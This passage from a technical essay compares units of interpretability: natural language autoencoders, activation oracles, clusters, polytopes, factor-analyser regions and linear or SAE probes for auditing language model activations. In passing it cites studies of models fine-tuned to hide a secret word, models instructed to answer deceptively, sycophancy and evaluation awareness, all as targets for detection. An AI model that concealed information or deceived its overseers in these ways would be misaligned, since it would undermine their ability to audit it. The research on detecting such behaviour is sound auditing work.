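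An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first is the verbaliser. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation h inserted in place of one token's encoding, and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The second is the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of

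‖h − ĥ‖²

over activations from a large body of text, after scaling them all to the same length. Dividing this average by the error from always guessing the mean activation, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the variance explained.

In the example of the four coloured shapes, this measure rewards the verbaliser much more for mentioning colour than for mentioning shape, whichever of them the auditor cares about. The shapes' mean is (0, 0), and each shape lies at a squared distance of 10 from it. If the verbaliser describes the red square only as "red", the best reconstruction is (3, 0), the squared error is 1, and the variance explained is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If it writes only "a square", the best reconstruction is (0, 1), the squared error is 9, and the variance explained is 0.1.

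Two untouched copies of the model can't begin training on this objective, because a verbaliser that has never received a middle-layer activation as input writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both copies a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five things a language model would most need to track at that point to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are another model's guesses about what the activation might contain, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

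The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original. In the versions for openly released models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. This stage raises the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gain is roughly logarithmic in the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

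This objective does not require readable English, since any code that the two copies share would satisfy it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the variance explained rose. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting away from that style.

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although a description can identify an activation without describing it well.

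NLAs take a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took 16 processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. Training an activation oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 processor-hours, on somewhat newer processors. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider reading every token impractical at around that length.

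### Russian answers to English questions

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over transcripts of these cases. In one, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

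They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual answer well before the model started writing in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero, so the NLA wasn't simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

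The model's fixation on the user's "real" language, based on so little evidence, suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English and left the response in Russian, a model trained on the pair would learn to look for signs that an English prompt was originally Russian. The team searched the data and found such pairs.

The hypothesis came from the descriptions, and the training data provided evidence for it. The case is weaker support for the claim that dictionaries lack the necessary entries, since Russian is a common enough topic that a large SAE would probably have an entry for it. But an active "Russian" entry would not by itself have shown that the model was treating Russian as the user's native language, which was the detail that pointed to mistranslated data.

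### Open descriptions and direct questions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question in the Russian case. They also give more weight to unprompted descriptions. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question makes "yes" a plausible guess even if the activation contains no such information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when asked for specifics.

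Researchers can correct for some of these biases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks the oracle "evaluation or deployment?" with the options in both orders and averages the results, in case the oracle favours the option it read last. It also compares how strongly the oracle leans towards each word instead of recording only the answer. This comparison can make a large difference. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle that usually answered "no" was right only 50% of the time, which is chance. But when each sycophantic case was paired with an ordinary one, the oracle leaned further towards "yes" on the sycophantic case in 83% of pairs.

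That result comes from *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), which also reported several improvements to the training. The researchers suspected that the LatentQA questions were part of the problem, because activations often don't contain the answers and the oracle may learn to guess. They replaced them with questions about the model's own written reasoning. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The activations from the first part should help answer the question, but the words of the first part alone should not be enough. This change alone raised the score on a new benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Three further changes raised it to 0.435: training on text the model itself had written, reading five adjacent layers, and doubling the strength of the inserted activation. The improved oracles were less vague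 but still hallucinated frequently.

Open descriptions have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out what the auditor wanted to know. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to describe how fine-tuning had changed a model, by giving the verbaliser the difference between the activations before and after. For models that had learned to hide a secret word, the descriptions tended not to mention the concealment at token positions where they often named the word, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that one dominant concept may crowd out another in such a short text. For models trained on bad advice, the descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing.

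Some methods combine the two approaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbaliser further to answer questions, and it did better than a model trained on question answering from the start. But a model that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text was often about as good and took less compute to train. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has the reader write a description before it receives any question and evaluates the description afterwards, so the question can't influence the description. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) converts the activation into a short list of active concepts before a language model answers, which reintroduces something like a feature dictionary.

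### What a tool describes and what researchers fit it on

A defender of features can object that an NLA is trained on a very large number of activations before it describes a new one. If the new state had nothing in common with earlier ones, the verbaliser would have no basis for describing it. On this view, reading whole states depends on recurring structure just as much as an SAE does.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues took analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to the verbaliser. Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the word that completes the analogy, and they hardly ever contained the subtracted word. The figure was still 77–82% for analogies where the activation for the third word alone (here, "woman") never led to the answer. This is good evidence that the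 verbalisers, which had learned only from single, unmodified activations, picked up directions that keep roughly the same meaning from one word to another.

This supports the objection as an account of how verbalisers work, but it leaves open what they should describe. The unit a tool describes is separate from the data researchers use to fit it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts a direction from an SAE's dictionary into a language model, much as an activation oracle receives a state, and trains the model to explain it. The same kind of verbaliser can therefore describe either a dictionary direction or a whole state. Conversely, an SAE describes a single state when someone lists the dictionary entries active on one token.

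| Tool | What it describes | What researchers fit it on |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled SAE entry | One direction, across inputs | Activations from many inputs |
| An SAE's list of active entries for a token | One state | Activations from many inputs |
| SAEVerbalizer | One direction | Many dictionary directions |
| SelfIE | One state | Nothing beyond the model's ordinary training |
| Activation oracle | One or more states | About a million examples |
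| Natural language autoencoder | One state | Activations from a large body of text |

Any informative description needs reusable parts, such as words. A term that applied to only one state would name that state but give no information about it. Reading whole states is therefore compatible with the existence of recurring features. The argument for it is that a sentence about the particular state is more useful to an auditor with one transcript than a list of feature strengths from a fixed dictionary.

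The data a verbaliser was fitted on still limit where it works. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied existing NLAs to fine-tuned versions of the models those NLAs were fitted on. For lightly fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the variance explained stayed the same or rose. For copies of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hide a word, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the hidden word, where fine-tuning had moved the activations furthest. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code, had changed so much that the original NLA was unusable.

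## The case for clusters and regions of similar states

A verbaliser's sentence about one state doesn't show which other inputs would have produced a similar state. A feature shows what inputs have in common, but only by splitting each state into parts. A middle option is to keep each state whole and group the states that lie close together, so that the unit of analysis is the group, or the region of activation space it occupies.

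The main risk of grouping similar states is losing information, as when two groups of the four coloured shapes captured colour but lost shape. The case for regions therefore depends on whether a network treats nearby states alike and whether a method can describe the differences that remain within a group.

### Clusters as vehicles

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, was answering sceptics who thought that a trained network merely fits its training examples. He pointed out that many networks also give correct answers on inputs they have never received, which calls for an explanation. The explanation might lie in what the network's hidden layers (those between input and output) represent, but then one has to know which things in those layers are the vehicles. A good way of picking them out, he argued, should:

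- abstract away from particular activations and connection weights, which differ between networks that do the same job;
- capture the mechanism by which the network does its task;
- apply equally to other networks trained on that task; and
- help explain how the network gets new inputs right.

Shea thought that the usual approach failed to meet these conditions because of what he called the "microfeatural assumption". On this assumption, each neuron stands for a small property, and a pattern of activity across the layer represents the combination of those properties. But the inputs that activate a neuron often have so little in common that its "property" becomes a long list of alternatives. Adding one neuron to the layer changes what every pattern represents, and two networks trained on the same task rarely have matching neurons. The same procedure would also assign properties to the neurons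 of an untrained network with random connections, even though there is no reason to think that such a network represents anything.

He proposed that the vehicles are clusters. To find them, a researcher runs the training examples through the trained network, keeps those it classifies correctly, and plots the hidden layer's activation for each as a point. The points often form clusters, and each cluster is one vehicle, however many neurons it involves. In the more radical of his two versions, differences within a cluster don't count, much as a digital computer treats all voltages below a threshold as 0. In the milder version, the cluster centres are the basic vehicles, and every activation is a combination of them.

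On this view, closeness matters because the connections into the next layer are fixed after training, so nearby activations send nearly the same signals onward. The network can also learn weights that give distant activations similar effects, but nearby activations start out similar whatever the weights are.

His main example was NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert written letters into phonemes, the sounds of speech. Each output neuron stood for one phoneme, and the outputs did not mark which phonemes were vowels. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, who built the network, paired each hidden activation with its nearest neighbour, then paired the pairs, and so on until they had a tree. The tree divided broadly into vowels and consonants, so the hidden layer apparently separated the two as a step towards finding the right phoneme.

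According to Shea, a cluster represents the task-relevant property that its members share and that distinguishes them from members of other clusters. One of NETtalk's clusters therefore represents "vowel". When a letter in an unfamiliar word produces an activation in that cluster, the network treats the letter as it treated vowels in training, which helps explain how it can get the sound right. If the letter stands for a consonant, the network has misrepresented it, so the theory allows for error.

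Another of his examples, closer to today's language models, is a network that Elman trained in 1990 to predict the next word in a text. Its clusters were nested, with nouns separate from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals.

Clusters better explain how a network handles new examples of a familiar kind than how it handles new combinations. Suppose the coloured-shape network had been trained on only the first three pictures and had formed one cluster for each. The blue circle would belong to none of them, although we could predict its position exactly from the directions for colour and shape. Shea accepts that his theory allows only limited combination. Each cluster represents a complete claim about the current input, such as "this is a vowel", rather than a part that the network could reuse in other claims.

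### From single neurons to learned directions

Shea was criticising the use of single neurons as units, two decades before researchers trained SAEs on commercial language models. Most of his objections don't apply to the directions that SAEs learn. A direction can involve every neuron in a layer, and it survives a rotation that changes what each neuron responds to. It can also have a counterpart in another network, as Bricken and colleagues found for their Arabic entry. The entries they rated were much easier to interpret than neurons, so the contents of those entries were not just long lists of alternatives.

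The objection about untrained networks still partly holds, because when Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights, it had many entries for single words. But the objection also applies to clusters, because even a random network gives nearly identical inputs nearly identical activations, so any clusters in the inputs will tend to reappear in its hidden layers.

Shea also allowed for something like directions. He wrote that if some clusters are sums of others, only the basic ones are primitive vehicles, and that researchers could look for them with principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. He worried that many sets of axes can describe the same points equally well. To avoid an arbitrary choice, he wanted most of the components to correspond to clusters that actually occur.

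The four pictures don't meet this requirement. A state that was only red would be (3, 0), and one that was only square would be (0, 1), but neither occurs because every picture has both a colour and a shape. Similarly, no text is French without also being about something. Among the possible axes, an SAE's training instead favours those that need only a few active entries for each state. It is still disputed whether something that never occurs on its own can be a vehicle. Someone who thinks it can will prefer directions, at least for properties that combine freely.

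### Comparing networks by their distances

The cluster theory also contributed to a dispute about whether activations in two different networks could ever have the same content. The philosopher Paul Churchland held that an activation's content depends on its position in activation space, and at first he took each axis, and so each neuron, to stand for a property. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore replied that layers with different numbers of neurons could then never have the same content. For example, a layer with axes for "wet" and "drinkable" cannot represent quite the same thing as one with a further axis for "H₂O".

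By 1998, Churchland had come to think that content depends partly on where an activation lies relative to other meaningful activations. Shea traces the change to work by Laakso and Cottrell, who had found a way to compare networks without matching their neurons. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using four ways of encoding the samples and hidden layers of one to ten neurons. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of samples, about 196,000 pairs, and ranked the pairs by distance. They scored how well the rankings from two networks agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Networks with at least three hidden neurons scored highly against each other, even when their sizes and input encodings differed.

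The four coloured shapes and their rotated version would get a perfect score of 1, because the rotation leaves every distance unchanged.

This is a good answer to the objection about numbers of neurons, but it doesn't favour clusters over directions, because the rotation preserves both. And as Shea notes, two networks could score highly because their points have the same arrangement, even if those points don't form clusters.

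Shea and Churchland also disagree about what the distances contribute. For Churchland, the arrangement of the points helps determine their content. Shea uses the distances only to identify the clusters. On his view, two networks that each have a vowel cluster share that content even if the cluster has different neighbours in each. A high similarity score would then be enough to show that two networks have the same contents, but networks with a low score could also have the same contents. The cluster theory also answers another complaint from Fodor and Lepore, that it makes no sense to speak of similar contents without saying what would make contents identical. On this theory, two contents are identical if their clusters represent the same property.

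Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested these ideas on many more small networks. Some networks sorted photographs of faces accurately but differed in which faces lay close together. Only networks with larger hidden layers, of 80 neurons, arranged the faces consistently. This fits the view that a network can have the right clusters without any particular arrangement of them.

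The results for colour fit Churchland's view better. Networks that sorted samples by hue, lightness or saturation developed consistent arrangements of activations that matched human judgements of which colours are alike. Townsend concluded that the resemblance between these arrangements and the structure of the task explains the networks better than clusters do. Cluster labels alone would leave out, for example, that orange lies between red and yellow. When a task has this kind of order, the distances between regions seem worth keeping.

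### Polytopes

The same distance may matter more in one part of activation space than in another, because the next layer may respond sharply to a small change in one place but barely respond to a large change elsewhere. Shea suggested adjusting cluster boundaries to account for this. Other researchers have defined regions directly by how the network processes the activations inside them. They call these regions polytopes, the general name for shapes with flat sides.

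One version comes from the philosopher Azhar, whose work Townsend describes. Azhar divides a hidden layer's activation space according to the output that each activation would produce, so the boundaries depend on the network's weights and not on where a sample of points happens to clump. The content of a region is the class of inputs that contributes most to the mutual information between inputs and regions, a measure of how much one tells about the other. Take ten inputs, five each from classes A and B, and suppose that all the A's and one B fall in the same region. The contribution of each class is

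p(class, region) · log₂[p(class, region) / (p(class) · p(region))].

For A, this is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.37 bits, and for B, 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3), or about −0.16 bits. The region therefore represents A, and the stray B is an error.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) divide the space more finely. Each ReLU neuron has a flat boundary between the activations that turn it on and those that leave it off. Together, the boundaries of all the neurons in the later layers cut the space into polytopes. The same neurons are on throughout a polytope, so the network applies a single linear map plus a constant there.

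Two states can point in the same direction but affect the next layer differently. Suppose the layer with the coloured shapes feeds a neuron that computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 3), where n₁ and n₂ are the two numbers in the state. The neuron outputs 1 for the red square and 0 for the other three pictures. Doubling the red circle's state from (3, −1) to (6, −2) keeps its direction but changes the neuron's output from 0 to 1, the same as for the red square. Black and colleagues found a comparable effect in an image classifier. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

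The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The same difficulty led Bricken and colleagues to look for features instead of listing whole states. Black and colleagues respond by grouping nearby polytopes, and they suggest that such a group is the basic unit of meaning. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether a single neuron is on, so the network usually processes their activations similarly.

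They tested three predictions. The first was that small regions would each have a single meaning, even where a direction has several. Most clusters of activations from the image classifier and from GPT-2, an early language model, had one meaning, such as strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Clustering worked even when they recorded only which neurons were on. However, directions they extracted from the same models also mostly had one meaning each, so the experiment doesn't show that regions are the better unit.

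The second prediction was correct. Polytope boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. Another prediction was that rescaling an activation would change the network's predicted class where boundaries were dense. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest at about half the activation's original size, but the class also changed when the activation was enlarged, where there were few boundaries.

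Black and colleagues were not sure that polytopes were worth the extra difficulty, because they had no way to break a polytope description into parts that can be understood separately. They also pointed out that clustering is equivalent to using a sparse dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time. A TopK SAE with k = 1 works in much the same way, except that it can also adjust the entry's strength. Plain clustering therefore resembles a very restricted SAE, and an obvious improvement is to describe each state with a few more numbers.

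### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s that they believe nobody had previously applied to language models. It gives every region a centre and a small set of directions of its own. An activation x in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

The vector μₖ is the region's centre, or centroid. The columns of the matrix Wₖ are its local directions, and the vector z contains the activation's coordinates along them. The last term, ε, is noise that varies independently in each dimension. In the model, the coordinates in z follow a standard normal distribution, so each region is a cloud of points around μₖ, stretched along the local directions.

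Nothing marks in advance which region an activation belongs to, so the method works out a probability for each:

Rₖ(x) = πₖ p(x | k) / [π₁ p(x | 1) + π₂ p(x | 2) + …].

Here πₖ is the share of all activations that region k accounts for, and p(x | k) is the density of its cloud at x. An activation deep inside one cloud has a probability close to 1 for that region, while an activation between two clouds has its probability split between them. To rebuild an activation, the method estimates its coordinates z in each region, computes μₖ + Wₖz, and averages the results, weighted by these probabilities.

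Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these models on the residual streams of two openly released language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used two layers from each, about one-third and two-thirds of the way through, and tried 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at each layer, with ten local directions per region. They set the starting centres by ordinary clustering, then adjusted the centres, local directions, noise and shares together to make 100 million activations as probable as possible. Like training an SAE, this needed no labels.

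The method can describe the four coloured shapes using two regions with one local direction in each. As in plain clustering, the centres are (3, 0) for red and (−3, 0) for blue. Both regions also have the local direction (0, 1), along which squares lie at +1 and circles at −1, so the region gives the colour and the coordinate along this direction gives the shape. Regions for squares and circles, with colour as the local direction, would contain the same information, but training would favour the colour regions because the points in each are closer together.

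Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.25 in each dimension. The red square has a probability of almost 1 of belonging to the red region. The method treats part of the picture's distance from the centre as noise, so it multiplies the offset by 1/(1 + 0.25) and rebuilds the picture as (3, 0.8). The squared error is 0.04, compared with 1 for plain clustering.

The method does less well outside the regions it has learned. An activation unlike those in the training data still goes to the nearest region, even if no region fits it, a limitation that Shafran and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a purple square at (0.1, 1) would get a probability of about 0.92 for red and 0.08 for blue, and its reconstruction would be (2.5, 0.8), almost as red as a red square. The two global directions would represent purple easily because it lies between red and blue.

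The method also has to learn "square" twice, once in each region, and nothing in the training links the two. The sign of a local direction is arbitrary, so +1 could mean "square" among the red pictures and "circle" among the blue ones. When a region has several local directions, even the choice of axes is arbitrary, because any rotation describes the same cloud. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole set of local directions as a single unit.

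This repetition adds many directions when properties combine freely. If three of ten yes-or-no properties determined the regions, there would be eight regions, and each would need its own copy of the directions for the other seven properties, or 56 directions in all. Ten global directions would represent the same properties. Local directions are more efficient for differences that arise only in certain contexts, such as the difference between a spy thriller and a detective story, which rarely applies outside texts about fiction.

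### What the regions contain

Some of the regions that Shafran and colleagues found were narrow, containing one word or a fixed pattern of words, such as "in" or "National" in different contexts. Others were broad and covered a theme, such as genres of film. Increasing the number of regions produced more narrow ones, especially in Gemma, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions. Variation inside broad regions usually concerned meaning, while variation inside narrow ones more often concerned form, such as punctuation or capital letters. The language model GPT-5-mini supplied these labels. Human annotators agreed perfectly with one another on which regions were broad, but only weakly on whether a local direction of variation concerned meaning or form, so the finding about variation is less secure.

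When the researchers moved the model's state towards the centre of the region for "National", words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" became more likely. Adding one local direction made "League" and "Hockey" more likely, and adding another did the same for "Committee" and "Congress". A narrow region can represent a word once, by its centre, and use local directions for the contexts, whereas Bricken and colleagues' dictionary had many separate entries for "the".

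Moving a state towards a centre also reduces the state's other features, while adding a feature leaves them unchanged. If we move the blue square all the way to the red centre, it becomes (3, 0), which is red but has no shape. Adding (6, 0) instead would turn it into a red square.

Many concepts seem to cover more than one region. One neighbourhood in Llama contained separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the models that had 8,000 each and asked GPT-5-mini whether the three regions with the nearest centres shared the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. The researchers suggest that a concept too curved or complex for one region may be spread over several neighbours. Someone would then still have to decide which regions belong together, much as users of an SAE must decide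 which entries do.

### How interpretable the parts are

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each reconstruction a person could understand with their method and with publicly available SAEs. For 50 activations per method, they divided each reconstruction into the parts that the method adds together and judged whether each part was interpretable. The interpretability fraction is the total length of the interpretable parts divided by the total length of all parts. For the red square, the parts are the centre (3, 0) and the offset (0, 0.8). If only the centre were interpretable, the fraction would be 3/3.8, or 0.79.

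The average was 0.96 for the factor analysers and 0.29 for the SAEs. This gap may overstate the advantage of regions, because the two methods were tested differently. An SAE entry counted as interpretable if a language model judged its existing Neuronpedia description relevant to the token in context. A poor description, or one that fits only an entry's strongest activations, would therefore lower the SAE's score.

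Annotators judged local offsets without a description that could be wrong. For each offset, they compared the ten activations in the same region with the most similar coordinates to the ten with the least similar ones. They counted the offset as interpretable if the token shared a concept with the first group that was absent or much weaker in the second. This test shows that the coordinates sort activations sensibly, but an annotator can pass an offset without having a label that would apply to the next activation. The SAE entries might well have scored higher on the same test, with strongly and weakly activating inputs as the two groups.

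The weighting by length may also favour the factor analysers. A region's centre includes whatever all activations at that layer have in common, which can make it long, and one description of the region is enough for all of that length to count as interpretable. An SAE can put the common part into its constant vector, which is not one of its features. A factor analyser also usually has only two parts to explain for each activation, whereas an SAE has many. Having fewer parts makes the description easier to read, but it can also mean that the description leaves things out.

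The reconstruction errors give some idea of how much it leaves out. Plain clustering with the same number of regions had errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the factor analysers', so the local directions capture some of what the centres miss. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs were more accurate in every setting, but in their figures the SAEs had lower errors at every number of regions only in Gemma's earlier layer and Llama's later one. In Gemma's later layer, the factor analyser with 32,000 regions did slightly better than the SAE, with an error of 4.48 against 4.60, and in Llama's earlier layer all three sizes of factor analyser did much better. However, with a centre and ten directions per region, the largest factor analysers contain about 352,000 vectors, compared with roughly 65,000 entries in the SAE for Gemma and 131,000 in the one for Llama.

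## What probes show, and whether a direction keeps its meaning

Reconstruction error measures how much of an activation a method captures, but a method can capture most of it and still miss the one property an auditor cares about. Probes test for one property at a time. Researchers label the inputs themselves, so they know the right answers and can set the same task for methods that use features and methods that use whole activations.

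### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers run a model on statements they have labelled true or false and save an activation for each. In slightly simpler notation than Barez and colleagues use, a linear probe then predicts the label as

ŷ = g(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. For a yes-or-no property, g is usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns a score s into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. It usually includes a penalty on large weights, called regularisation.

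A probe for "square" trained on the four coloured shapes might learn w = (0, 2) and b = 0. The red square, (3, 1), then scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The red circle, (3, −1), scores −2, which gives 0.12.

This success is consistent with both the feature view and the whole-state view. The same weights work on red and blue pictures, so the probe has found one direction with the same meaning across inputs. But in a real model the probe typically puts some weight on every number in the activation, so it needs the whole state to compute its score. Its success also doesn't rule out regions, because if squares and circles formed two compact clusters, the direction from one centre to the other would separate them just as well.

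Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the examples reliably but backwards.

### What a successful probe licenses

A high score on new examples shows that a probe of that kind can decode the property from the activation, but the model may not use the property, or may use a different direction from the probe's. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can learn a direction that has almost no effect on the output.

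They studied probes for numerical properties, which training fits by minimising the squared error. One can describe any set of activations along uncorrelated directions called principal components. The probe's weight on each component is then

weight = c / (v + λ/n),

where v is the variance of the activations along the component, c is the component's covariance with the property, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the regularisation. Suppose the property has a variance of 1. One component has v = 9 and c = 2.4, which is a correlation of 0.8. Another hardly varies at all, with v = 0.0001 and c = 0.001, a correlation of only 0.1. Without regularisation, the weights are 0.27 and 10. The probe still gets most of its accuracy from the first component, but anyone who moves an activation along the probe's direction will mainly change the second. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become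 0.26 and 0.01, and the problem disappears.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They took the activation for one person, replaced its value along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. With the unregularised probe's direction, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a regularised probe's direction it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got with a direction trained to change the output. On the data used for fitting, however, the unregularised probe had decoded the year much more accurately than the regularised probe or the trained direction.

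Testing the bad probe in Llama on new inputs would have revealed the problem, because its error rose sharply there. The same test would not have revealed it in the second model, a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. In that model, the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the regularised one even on held-out data, but steering with it still had virtually no effect. The theory doesn't cover logistic probes, which include most probes for truth or deception.

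Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined such a probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features on both lists changed the answer for 13–27% of statements, compared with 6% for the same number of features found only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Some of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the output. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% versus 8.5%.

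A poor probe result can mislead too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. It reports that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but swapping activations had no effect on the output.

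### Probing features and probing whole activations

If a feature dictionary separates a model's concepts correctly, a probe trained on the dictionary's entries should need less data than one trained on the raw activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

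Their five baseline methods used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, boosted decision trees, small neural networks, and nearest neighbours, which gives an activation the label of the training activations closest to it. Of these, nearest neighbours comes closest to the idea that regions are the right unit. For their SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then applied logistic regression to the strengths of those entries.

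With so many methods and settings, one of the SAE probes was bound to win on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added. Suppose logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89. Adding the SAE probe then lowers the recorded score from 0.91 to 0.89, because they would choose the probe for its higher validation score.

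In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the test selected SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder, since a good dictionary should help most when the labels provide little information. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average score at any setting.

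Two further conditions made the validation data unreliable, so the researchers compared SAE probes with logistic regression directly. SAE probes did worse on average when some training labels were wrong, and on eight tasks where the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. In one of these tasks, a dictionary entry for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet worked across languages, but a clear label in one language evidently does not guarantee that an entry will work in others.

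SAE probes did have some practical uses. An entry that responded to ungrammatical text helped the researchers find many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the single entry was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

These results count against the claim that current dictionaries are a better starting point than raw activations for finding a property someone has already labelled. They are not evidence against directions, because logistic regression on the raw activation also finds a direction. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) blame badly learned dictionaries rather than the idea of sparse features. In their simulations, a method given the correct directions recovered the active features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. Kantamneni and colleagues are less sure that better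 dictionaries would help, and suggest that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

How well SAE probes do in these comparisons depends heavily on the baseline. Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each entry's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. When they also let the baselines use every token, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the figure fell to 8.7%.

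Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI found in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that SAE probes using the highest strengths beat raw-activation probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o. Their raw-activation probes used either the last token or each neuron's highest value, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that the latter works poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies also differ in their classifiers and choice of features.

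Tillman and Mossing got their best results by adding a question to the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and probing the activation after the question. This took more computation but needed fewer labelled examples and worked well on new kinds of input. A model evidently doesn't compute every property in an equally accessible form for every text, and what a probe can find at the last token depends on what the model has just been asked to do.

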